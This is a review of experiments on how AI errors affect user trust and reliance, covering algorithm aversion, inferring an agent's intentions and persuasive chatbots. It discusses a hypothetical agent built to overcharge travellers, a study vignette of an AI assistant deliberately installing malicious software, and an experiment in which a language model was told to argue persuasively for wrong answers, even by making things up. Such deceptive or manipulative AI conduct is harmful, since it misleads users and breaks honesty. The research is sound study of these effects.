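If people assume that tasks easy for humans are also easy for AI, an AI that fails on simple tasks should lose more users than one that fails equally often on hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from a row of three linked boxes to a branching diagram of seven. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

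Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing their own instructions for it. If it drew the right diagram, they won $0.50. For each diagram, a computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Because a bid affected only whether participants bought the chance, not how much they paid, their best strategy was to bid what it was worth to them.

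More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid an average of $0.23, compared with $0.25 for those who had seen them on complex ones. This difference was not statistically significant, and it did not grow when there were several errors.

Anthis and colleagues explain the result by separating two properties of an error pattern. Alignment is how well the pattern fits what the user expected, and clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A calculator's abilities are unlike a person's, since it multiplies perfectly but cannot hold a conversation, yet people rely on it because they know exactly what it is for. In the experiment, participants saw the diagrams in order of complexity, with all the errors at one end. Failures on simple diagrams were surprising, but the pattern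 was as easy to notice as the more familiar pattern of failures on complex ones. A participant who noticed it could bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, so her average bid might not change.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because every participant saw an orderly pattern of errors. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment in which errors occur at random or depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in the labels. If the clarity of the pattern matters, those errors should lower bids more than errors on simple diagrams do.

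The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, an easy failure lowered beliefs by only about 5 percentage points more than a hard one, a difference worth 2.5 cents to someone who bids the expected value of a $0.50 prize. Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and their estimate of roughly 1 cent has a margin of error of about 2 cents. Their participants' bids also responded weakly to evidence in general. Watching the tool succeed on nine diagrams instead of five raised bids by only 6 cents, although the observed success rate was 40 percentage points higher.

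The studies also differed in how much evidence participants saw. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants judged the AI after one revealed answer, and Anthis and colleagues' participants after ten. Suppose five of the ten diagrams were easy and five were hard, and that the invented success rates for able and weak agents apply. After one error, the user should be more than 99% sure that the agent is able, whether the error was on an easy or a hard diagram. After five errors, she should be at least 95% sure that it is weak. Difficulty would matter much only after three errors, when the chance that the agent is able would be 60% if the errors were on easy diagrams and 90% if they were on hard ones. On these figures, the ability model itself predicts that a mistake on an easy task lowers the user's confidence most when she has seen little else.

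The diagrams may also have been too similar in difficulty. Only 9% of people failed Dreyfuss and Raux's average easy-failure problem, while 77% failed the average hard one. By contrast, most adults could probably draw any of the ten diagrams, though the complex ones would take longer.

Two of Anthis and colleagues' other results suggest that errors on easy tasks still matter to some people. Participants who had seen errors on simple diagrams afterwards rated AI as less helpful to them in general. And among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on simple diagrams bid less than those who had seen five on complex ones. People who follow AI news may already know that AI fails at unexpected things, and so generalise less from such errors. But the researchers found the difference in bids in an exploratory analysis that compared many groups,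 so it needs a separate test.

### From one question to another

In the ability model, one answer changes the user's expectations for every other task in the same domain, but the width of a domain is unspecified. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, had already studied how far people generalise from one answer. They measured the "human generalization function", which describes how likely a person thinks a language model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

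Vafa and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. Participants then saw the model's answer to a second question and estimated again. The questions covered 79 kinds of task, from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, is no reason to expect correct arithmetic. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 responses in total.

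The researchers trained a small language model on the responses to predict when people would revise an estimate. Given one pair of questions where people had changed their beliefs and one where they had not, it identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the answer shown was correct. So people generalise in fairly consistent ways. The trained model predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one of its examples, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour changed expectations for a difficult chemistry question, but a correct answer had little effect. The ability model predicts the same pattern.

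People who generalise consistently can get less use from a better AI. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get no errors. If she assumes that the second can do all mathematics, she will get wrong answers to her single-variable problems, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

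To look for this effect in real systems, the researchers compared eight language models of the time with the predicted beliefs. When they treated using a model that would fail and not using one that would succeed as equally bad mistakes, GPT-4 matched the predicted beliefs best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When they scored the models for a user who would want 99% confidence before relying on one, GPT-4 came last at 0.379. However, the scores at that level were very close, with the best model at 0.392. The beliefs also came from the trained predictor, not from people deciding whether to use each AI.

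Most of these models are now obsolete, but later work describes the same kind of inference. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, note that people who have seen language models write poems and answer intricate questions assume, wrongly, that the models can also do simple arithmetic. Efforts to teach users where a model tends to fail have not fully corrected this assumption.

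### From one task to the next

Vafa and colleagues' participants saw a single answer from an AI they knew nothing about. Someone who has used one agent for a while may generalise further. Biswas and colleagues gave 240 participants ten trials each on three tasks. The simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. The tasks came in random order, and participants saw the correct answer after every trial.

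Participants carried some of their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. A person who finished a task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate than another person did began the next task with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this difference could arise without learning, because people who give generous ratings tend to do so every time. The random order provides a better test. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted people's beliefs at the start of the next one, but not once the analysis included what they had come to believe about the previous task. This is consistent with people carrying over their own impression of the AI.

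Biswas and colleagues take full resetting as the rational standard and treat any carryover as a bias. That is too strict for one agent doing several tasks. Good agents tend to be good at many things, partly because the same underlying model and the same developer are behind all of them. A user who knows an agent's accuracy on one task should carry over a share of what she has learned:

rational carryover = variance between agents ÷ (variance between agents + variance between one agent's tasks)

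The formula assumes that she has learned the agent's accuracy on the first task precisely, and that both kinds of variation follow a bell curve. If agents' overall accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, and a typical agent's accuracy across tasks has a standard deviation of 15 points, the rational carryover is 100 ÷ (100 + 225), or 0.31, which is close to what participants did. Full resetting is rational only if agents don't differ in overall accuracy.

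Carryover misled participants in this experiment because the researchers had set the three accuracies in advance, and good performance on images did not imply good performance on grammar. But participants could not have known that. To show that people carry over too much, researchers would have to draw agents and tasks from a population where they know how strongly performance on one task predicts performance on another.

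Biswas and colleagues found that, within a task, people update their beliefs at about half the Bayesian rate implied by their own forecasts. Before the task, each person forecast what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. The researchers used these forecasts to estimate the weight of each person's prior. Someone who starts at 0.80 and expects to move to 0.83 after a correct answer or 0.67 after a wrong one has a prior worth five imagined trials.

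The estimate stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 across several ways of handling forecasts that made no sense, such as expecting to trust the AI more after an error. The strictest check left only 3,430 belief changes. Random mistakes in people's forecasts would make their later updating look slower than it was, so people may update at more than half the Bayesian rate.

Participants' beliefs also affected whether they used the AI. When a belief was 10 points higher, the odds of delegating were roughly 20% higher. An extra 3 points carried over from an earlier task would therefore raise the odds by only about 5%. The effect could be larger after a very bad or very good first task. If two people's beliefs differed by 50 points after the first task, their starting beliefs for the second would differ by 15 to 20 points.

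### From one system to others

A poor answer from one AI may also make people less willing to try a different one. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) reports a survey experiment in which participants worked with several algorithms on different tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made participants less willing to use unrelated ones. To explain this, Richardson and colleagues propose that a failure lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together.

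Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, compared this reaction with how people respond to human mistakes. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people, most of them about government services such as unemployment and disability benefits. People were more inclined to generalise from one algorithm's mistake to another algorithm than from one official's mistake to another official. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing other people as individuals, but AI systems as outsiders that are much alike.

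In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same difference in four further experiments. They attribute it to people's belief that AI is inflexible and does not learn from its errors. The two explanations could both be true, since people who think AI systems cannot change might also see them as interchangeable.

Generalising from one agent to others extends the stopping effect for new users. A traveller who gives up on one railway's chat agent after a bad answer may not try another railway's agent, and so would never find out that it is better. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the two agents have in common. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies build their systems separately or buy them from different suppliers, so a fault in one is weak evidence about the rest. But if two railways use the same language model under different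 names, a bad answer from one is a fair reason to doubt the other.

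## Experiments on reading an agent's intentions

A wrong answer can make a user doubt an agent's motives as well as its accuracy. Suppose the railway company's chat agent recommends a £50 ticket to York when a £30 ticket is valid on the same train. The agent may have failed to find the cheaper ticket, or the company may have built it to sell more expensive ones. The traveller cannot see the agent's aims, so she has to infer them from its behaviour.

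### Working backwards from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people make such inferences by running planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. An observer starts with the actions and asks which goal would make them sensible. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

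The chance that an agent has a certain goal, given what it did, is proportional to how likely the goal seemed beforehand multiplied by the chance that an agent with that goal would act this way. The observer assumes that the agent usually, but not always, picks the best action, so the chance of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where the value is how well the action serves the goal and β (beta) is how reliably the agent picks the best one.

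Suppose the traveller thinks the agent could have one of two goals, saving passengers money or earning money for the company. Under each goal, the ticket that suits it is worth 2 points more than the other ticket. If β is 1, the agent has an 88% chance of recommending the ticket that suits its goal. The traveller starts out 80% sure that the agent aims to save her money.

| What the traveller has seen | Goal is to save her money | Goal is to earn money |
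|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 20% |
| One needless £50 recommendation | 35% | 65% |
| Two needless £50 recommendations | 7% | 93% |

What she learns depends on the situation as well as the action. If the £30 tickets had sold out, the agent would have recommended the £50 ticket whichever goal it had, and she would have learned nothing. She also learns less about the agent's goal from a mistake if she thinks the agent is less competent. With β at 0.5, the agent picks the ticket that suits its goal only 73% of the time, so one needless £50 recommendation raises her suspicion to 40% instead of 65%.

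To see whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants a set of 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze. The participants were told the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals, A, B or C. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a solid wall, they rated A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B and the dot still went around, they rated B much lower. If the dot then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds.

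Baker and colleagues compared several models of these ratings. In a model where the alien has one fixed goal, only clumsiness can explain a detour. The best-fitting model in this experiment let the alien change its goal, with a 25% chance of doing so after every step, so older actions quickly lose their influence. Someone who thinks an agent's aims can change therefore has good reason to give its latest behaviour extra weight, which may be another source of recency effects.

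The maze task was much easier than the traveller's task. Participants knew that the dot had a goal and could choose it from a list of three. The traveller has to think of the possible goals herself, and a company that wanted to sell her more expensive tickets would have reason to hide that goal. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) brought the theory closer to her problem by modelling how an observer decides whether one character is helping or hindering another, for example when the second character is trying to climb a hill.

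### Choosing examples that reveal how an agent acts

The traveller learns about the agent's goal only when her interests and the company's call for different tickets. A designer can help her learn faster by showing her such cases. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate Their Objectives* (2017), Sandy Huang and three colleagues chose demonstrations of a simulated car's driving that would be most informative to someone inferring its goals from its actions. They tried different ways of allowing for imperfect reasoning, and some produced demonstrations that helped people predict the car's behaviour in new situations better than demonstrations chosen by assuming perfect reasoning. They concluded that they still needed a better account of how people extrapolate from examples.

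A related method is to identify the situations in which a mistake would do the most harm. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) worked with policies, the rules that determine what an agent does in each situation. They call a situation critical if the best action is worth much more than the average action. Suppose a car can brake, steer left or steer right. Behind a lorry that has just stopped, braking might be worth 10 and the other actions 0, so the best action beats the average by 6.7. On an empty road, the values might be 10, 9 and 9, and the difference is only 0.7.

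The values come from the agent's training, so a list of its critical states shows which situations it has learned to treat as important. For example, passengers should not ride in a self-driving car whose list leaves out red lights.

In their first study, 72 people judged a policy that plays Pong, a simple table-tennis video game. Five groups saw critical states with at most one flaw, and a sixth learned only that the policy wins 95% of its games. Participants who saw a wrong move in a critical state trusted the policy much less, but leaving out a critical state or including a situation that wasn't critical did not significantly change their ratings. Even among participants who had seen only correct behaviour, nearly half would have taken control in a critical situation that resembled one the policy had handled well.

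The second study asked 60 people about two driving policies with nearly the same crash rate, one crash per 700 time steps and one per 640. The second policy had received less training and failed in a few simple traffic situations. Some participants saw ten critical states from each policy, while others saw random situations or a one-minute drive. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the less-trained policy. They also trusted that policy less, but the difference was not significant.

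Huang and colleagues also found that the critical-states group took control less often overall, even from the worse policy. The method helped people tell the two policies apart, but it may have made some of them too confident in the worse one.

Dan Amir and Ofra Amir's policy summaries (2018) apply a similar idea to agents that play Pac-Man. Their program measures how much better the best action is than the worst and picks short clips from the moments when the difference is largest. People identified the better of two agents more accurately from these clips than from clips chosen in simpler ways. That is an easier task than predicting what an agent will do next. *Evaluating critical points in trajectories* found that showing a mobile robot's changes of direction helped observers understand which places it preferred.

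The Pong study suggests that people notice when an agent does something bad but often miss its failure to do something good. If the railway company showed the traveller ten well-chosen answers, none of them about bicycles, she might not realise that the agent couldn't handle questions about bicycles.

### Competence and warmth

People judge one another's abilities and intentions, but they usually judge intentions in broad terms rather than inferring a specific goal. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, reviewed evidence that two dimensions recur in these judgements. Warmth covers traits related to intent, such as friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness, while competence covers traits related to ability, such as skill and intelligence. According to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), people judge warmth first,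 and it affects their reactions more than competence does.

*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies, with 3,300 people, testing whether people also judge AI by its warmth and competence. In one study, 99 people described their impressions of systems such as Siri, Netflix's film recommender and the game-playing program AlphaGo. On average, 9.4% of what they wrote concerned warmth and 10.7% concerned competence. In another, 154 people rated AI systems and found them more competent than warm. Virtual assistants scored fairly high on both, while game-playing systems seemed competent but cold. McKee and colleagues tentatively suggest that competence may come first in judgements of AI.

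People saw a system as warmer when its interests seemed to match theirs, but telling them what its designers had rewarded it for had little effect on how closely they thought those interests matched. Participants who read that the system was rewarded for helping people rated the match at 3.31 out of 5, compared with 3.15 for those who read that it was rewarded for something else.

Behaviour probably had more influence. In the last study, 1,040 people played two rounds of a game with an AI. Each player began a round with ten tokens and could give any number to the other, who received five times as many. Both players finished with 50 tokens if they both gave everything, and with 10 if neither gave anything. But a player did better by keeping tokens, whatever the other did. The researchers had trained three versions of the AI to share different amounts, and participants read a description of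 the version they would play with.

Before seeing any of the agent's choices, participants rated its most generous version at 3.08 out of 5 for warmth and its least generous at 2.26. The version accounted for about 9% of the variation in their ratings at that point and 31% after two rounds.

People who rated the AI as warmer gave it more tokens in both rounds. Competence ratings had no clear relation to gifts in the first round and a weaker relation than warmth ratings did in the second. McKee and colleagues asked for each rating after the participant had decided how much to give, so some people may have rated the AI as warm because they had just been generous to it. Competence also matters little in this game, whereas a traveller asking an agent for advice needs it to be competent as well as well-meaning.

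Most participants in research on intentions watch or read about short, scripted behaviour and lose nothing if they misjudge it. Players of this game could lose money by misjudging intentions, but each token was worth one cent and nobody could earn more than 60 cents in a round. A passenger who may overpay by £20 has more reason to think about an agent's purpose.

In later work, *The silicon service spectrum* found that people also see chatbots mainly in terms of warmth and competence. *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rated language models about as warm as other people and more competent. *From tools to thieves* (2025) notes that earlier research found people rely more on AI they think is warm. A company can make its agent sound friendly without changing what it recommends, so warmth can make people rely more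 on its advice even when the advice is no better.

### Inability and bad faith

The traveller should react differently to a mistake than to a deliberate overcharge. If the agent gave the wrong fare because it cannot handle railcards, she need only doubt what it tells her about railcards. If the company built it to overcharge her, she should doubt its advice wherever the company gains by misleading her. She could still believe it about departure times, since the company gains little when she misses her train.

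One deception should count for more against an agent than one mistake, partly because able agents sometimes fail, whereas honest ones rarely deceive. A dishonest agent also has to give fair advice most of the time to keep its customers, so fair advice is only weak evidence of honesty. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), drawing on research about how people judge each other, notes that someone generally competent may still seem capable after occasional failures. People's judgments of warmth depend less on how well a task goes.

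Suppose an honest agent recommends a needlessly expensive ticket 1% of the time, by mistake, and a dishonest one does so 20% of the time. One such recommendation multiplies the odds that the agent is dishonest by 20. A fair recommendation divides those odds by only 1.24 (99% divided by 80%), so it takes about 14 fair recommendations to cancel one bad one. When the commuter was judging whether an agent was right 90% or 70% of the time, between four and five right answers cancelled one wrong one. The exact figures depend on the invented rates, but suspicion of bad faith will be slow to fade whenever a dishonest agent behaves well most of the time.

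A single error seldom shows whether an agent made a mistake or acted in bad faith. Suppose an agent sometimes misquotes fares. If it is just error-prone, half of its misquotes are too high. If it aims to earn money, 88% are too high. One high quote therefore favours the second explanation by only 1.8 to 1. Four high quotes in a row favour it by nearly 10 to 1, while two high and two low favour the first by nearly 6 to 1. A user needs to see several errors, and to know the right answers, before she can infer much from their direction. This is consistent with an experiment in which users of a misleading chatbot could not tell error from deception. The uncertainty also makes trust harder to repair, because an apology that suits a mistake may not suit a breach of good faith.

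### When one AI's misconduct counts against the rest

Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise from one algorithm's mistake to other algorithms. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked whether the same happens after deliberate wrongdoing. In their first study, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on the company's equipment as an excuse for falling behind, which got colleagues into trouble. In the other, it installed ordinary software by the normal procedure. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of that kind in general, were to do various immoral things.

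The second study repeated the story with 684 people. The assistant was now named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The table gives the average ratings of each group on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more likely to act immorally.

| Group rated | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct by one member |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
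| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, misconduct raised suspicion of chatbot assistants and human assistants by similar amounts. In the second, it raised suspicion of AIs in general by 1.1 points but did not significantly change ratings of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest it arises because people see AIs as similar to one another. They offer this explanation tentatively because they did not test it and had changed several things between the studies.

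The ratings also allow a less troubling explanation, which is that people already thought humans in general fairly likely to behave badly and learned nothing new from one more bad human assistant. People also know far more about humans than about AI, so one example would change their view of humans less. Although participants' opinion of AI changed more after they read about Ezal's misconduct, they still rated AIs in general as less likely to act immorally than humans in general.

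Participants also read in the story that the assistant had acted intentionally. A traveller who gets a needless £50 recommendation has to work out the assistant's intention herself and may never be sure of it. The studies therefore show how far suspicion spreads once people are convinced of bad faith, but not how often an ordinary error convinces them. They measured moral judgements, not whether participants would take advice from another AI.

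### Beliefs about autonomy and sentience

People's beliefs about what an AI is can also affect how they read its intentions. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) studied two such beliefs, that an AI can govern itself (autonomy) and that it can sense and feel (sentience), in four experiments with 2,702 people. Participants read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. The autonomous version could switch itself on and change its own goals, and the sentient version had moods and enjoyed a cool breeze.

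Participants who read about only Corion's autonomy or only its sentience inferred the other. In the first experiment, those who read that Corion was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it was not. In the second, a description of its feelings raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points. When participants in later experiments read about both properties, each had a much smaller effect on ratings of the other. A new user may assume that a chatbot that talks about feelings can also set its own goals, unless someone tells her otherwise.

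Autonomy consistently made AI in general seem more threatening, but the effect was small, about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment. Sentience increased the sense of threat in the second experiment but not in the two larger ones that followed. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news coverage after ChatGPT's release may explain the change, or that participants in the second experiment had assumed a sentient AI would also be autonomous. Averaged over all the measures, sentience had a larger effect than autonomy, mainly because it made people much more inclined to see a mind in Corion.

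None of the four experiments measured trust or asked participants to take Corion's advice. In McKee and colleagues' game, participants rated an AI that moved without prompting at 3.68 out of 5 for competence, compared with 3.36 for one that waited for them to press a button. An AI adviser that rebooks a passenger's train without being asked may therefore seem more capable than one that waits, and also more threatening.

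## Experiments on what a visible error does to acceptance of advice

A user's doubts about an agent matter most when they change how she responds to its next piece of advice. Much of the evidence for this effect comes from studies of forecasting. Statistical formulas have been more accurate than human forecasters in published comparisons since the 1950s, yet professionals and the public often prefer human forecasters.

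### Five studies of algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. For example, a driver who usually thinks little of picking a slow route to work herself may be reluctant to use her satnav again after it picks the same route.

In the first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They forecast how well real past students had done compared with their classmates, using details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third group did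 both, and a control group did neither.

All participants then made one choice for ten new students: whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or the model's. They earned $1 for each chosen forecast that came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The other studies changed the task, the bonus or the rival forecaster. In the airline studies, participants ranked American states by number of departing passengers. They made ten practice forecasts and then one that counted.

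| Study | Participants | What they forecast | Alternative to the model | Fall in the share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students' success | Own forecasts | 40 points |
| 2 | 206 | Students' success | Own forecasts | No comparison group |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 13 points |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 15 points |
| 4 | 354 | Students' success | Another participant's forecasts | 23 points |

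The last column compares people who saw both sets of forecasts with people who never saw the model's forecasts. Its figures are estimates from the paper's significance tests and could be off by a few points.

All participants should have chosen the model, because people's forecasts contained 15–29% more error than the model's for students and 90–97% more for airline passengers. Yet participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues left out the people who had seen the human do better, seeing the model's errors still significantly reduced the share who chose it in three of the four studies that had a comparison group. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

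### Whether people lose confidence in algorithms faster

Participants' confidence ratings support the proposed explanation. In the first study, people who had not seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in the model at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 2.6 for those who had. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.7 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. In all four studies that tested this, seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it. Seeing the human forecaster perform significantly lowered confidence in that person only when the forecaster was a stranger.

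But much of the lost confidence in the model corrected an overestimate. People in the first study's control group expected the model to come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. Judging by the bonuses it would have earned, it did so about 18% of the time. People who had watched only the model gave a lower estimate of 28%, which was still too high.

People who had seen only their own results also became more realistic about themselves. They expected their forecasts to come that close 27% of the time, compared with 37% in the control group. The true figure was about 14%. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. People who had watched only the model expected 15 from it, and people who had seen only their own results expected 8 from themselves, so both expectations were roughly half those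 of the control group. The evidence that people learn more from an algorithm's mistakes than from their own is therefore strong in the general confidence ratings and much weaker in the numerical estimates.

Some people chose themselves even though they expected the model to do at least as well, which is harder to explain. In the first study, those who had seen both sets of forecasts expected the model to come within 5 percentiles of the actual result 37% of the time, and themselves to do so 32% of the time. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

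One possible reason is that people will accept some bad forecasts for a chance of a perfect one. In later experiments, described by Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, he and Soaham Bharti found that the first unit of error bothers people more than the fifth, and the fifth more than the fifteenth. Suppose that displeasure grows with the square root of the error. A model that is always off by 4 then causes a displeasure of 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half causes an average displeasure of about 1.6, even though his average error is larger, at 5.

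Dietvorst and Bharti also found that people chose their own forecasts more often as outcomes became harder to predict, even if they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. This cannot fully explain the 2015 results, because participants in those airline studies thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Even among people who believed this, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

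None of the five studies isolates the effect of one error. Participants who watched the model saw 10 or 15 forecasts, most of them wrong by some amount. The forecasts about students missed by about 23 percentiles on average. No group saw a flawless model or one that made a single mistake. The studies show how people respond when they expect an algorithm to do well and then see its actual record. A model that did better than people expected might have gained users.

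### Bad advice from machines and from people

Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, came closer to isolating the effect of an error by measuring how forecasters used advice from a person or from automation before and after they received a bad piece of it. Participants did not generally use human advice more than automated advice, but after bad advice, their use of automated advice fell significantly more than their use of human advice. This is better evidence for a double standard than the choices participants made in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, because it ties the change in behaviour to the bad advice itself.

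Participants also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, though they had no relationship with either one. That sense of similarity may have made the human's errors easier to forgive, but the experiment does not establish this.

How people respond to bad advice from a machine also depends on whether it replaced a human or another machine. Prahl (2018), in *Mortal Versus Machine*, gave people advice on 20 forecasts and changed the adviser after the tenth. Right after the change, people used an automated adviser more if it had replaced a human than if it had replaced other automation. But once it gave bad advice, they used it less if it had replaced a human. Prahl suggests that having recently had a human adviser, whom they expect to be fallible, makes people more conscious that they expect a machine to be perfect. By this account, if a railway company replaced its ticket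 office with a chat agent, passengers would readily try the agent but judge its mistakes harshly.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg (2017) reported other experiments in *Theory of Machine*, in which advice influenced people more when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) includes this work and further experiments. Researchers asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

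The findings on algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had not seen the model perform were also more confident in it than in the human. Algorithm appreciation therefore seems common before people have experience with an algorithm, and aversion more common after they have seen it err.

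Whether people accept an algorithm's advice also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues saw a similar pattern across their studies, with people more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

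The type of decision may explain some of the remaining difference. Logg's participants could adjust their estimates part of the way towards the advice, while Dietvorst's had to use the algorithm for every forecast or for none. People who can adjust an algorithm's forecasts even slightly are much more willing to use it, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.

### Chatbots that argue for the wrong answer

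The algorithms in the forecasting studies gave numbers without arguing for them, but a chatbot can defend its advice, which might persuade people to overlook a poor record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), by Cameron Jones and four colleagues, reports four experiments on this possibility.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated how sure they were. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and answered each again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, even if it had to make things up. Conversations in the first experiment averaged just over a minute.

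The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a mixed adviser twice and an unhelpful adviser never. In the fifth and final conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment and final question | Feedback after each answer | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
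|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participant sure, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: participant sure, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Participants followed a helpful adviser much more often than an unhelpful one when they learned the right answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on whether they accepted the fifth. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is small enough to be due to chance. That experiment randomly assigned feedback among its 420 participants, so its results do not depend on comparing groups tested at different times.

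In the third experiment, the adviser's final answer was always wrong, and participants had started out right and, on average, 95% sure. The 67% and 21% are therefore the shares of participants who gave up a correct answer, and the higher figure is for those whose adviser had previously been faultless. Feedback had taught participants which adviser to believe, but they could not predict a faultless adviser's first mistake from its record. A few of those who kept their answer may have done so because the language model abandoned its assigned position, which happened in 8% of this experiment's conversations.

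The 61% who followed the unhelpful adviser in the first experiment include people who would have switched by chance. The researchers had chosen the question each participant was least sure about, with an average confidence of 21% on a scale where 0 means a pure guess. They calculated the share who would switch by chance as (1 − confidence) ÷ 2, or about 40%. The adviser's arguments therefore added roughly 20 percentage points despite four consecutive errors. In the fourth conversation, on a question participants had felt very sure about, only 35% of those who disagreed with the unhelpful adviser switched.

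The third experiment also measured how much the arguments added by giving some participants only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. With feedback, 25% followed the hint from a helpful source and 6% from an unhelpful one, compared with 67% and 21% in conversation. A good record made people more likely to accept both hints and conversational advice, and conversation increased acceptance whatever the source's record.

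#### Where trust started

Participants often accepted the AI's advice from the start. In the first conversation of the first experiment, before the adviser had any record, those who disagreed with it switched to its answer 80% of the time if it was going to be helpful, 77% if mixed and 56% if unhelpful. The unhelpful adviser was already arguing for a wrong answer, which probably explains its lower rate. By the fourth conversation, the rates were 95% for the helpful adviser, 54% for the mixed one and 35% for the unhelpful one.

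Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and that people mainly lose it when they see evidence of errors. In the fourth experiment, their planned test found no significant increase in acceptance above its starting level after a good record. However, the adviser had argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the final ones, which made an increase harder to detect. In a fairer comparison they added later, acceptance of the AI's advice rose from 74% to 90%. A good record may therefore build some trust, although trust has little room to grow.

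#### Comparing AI with human advisers

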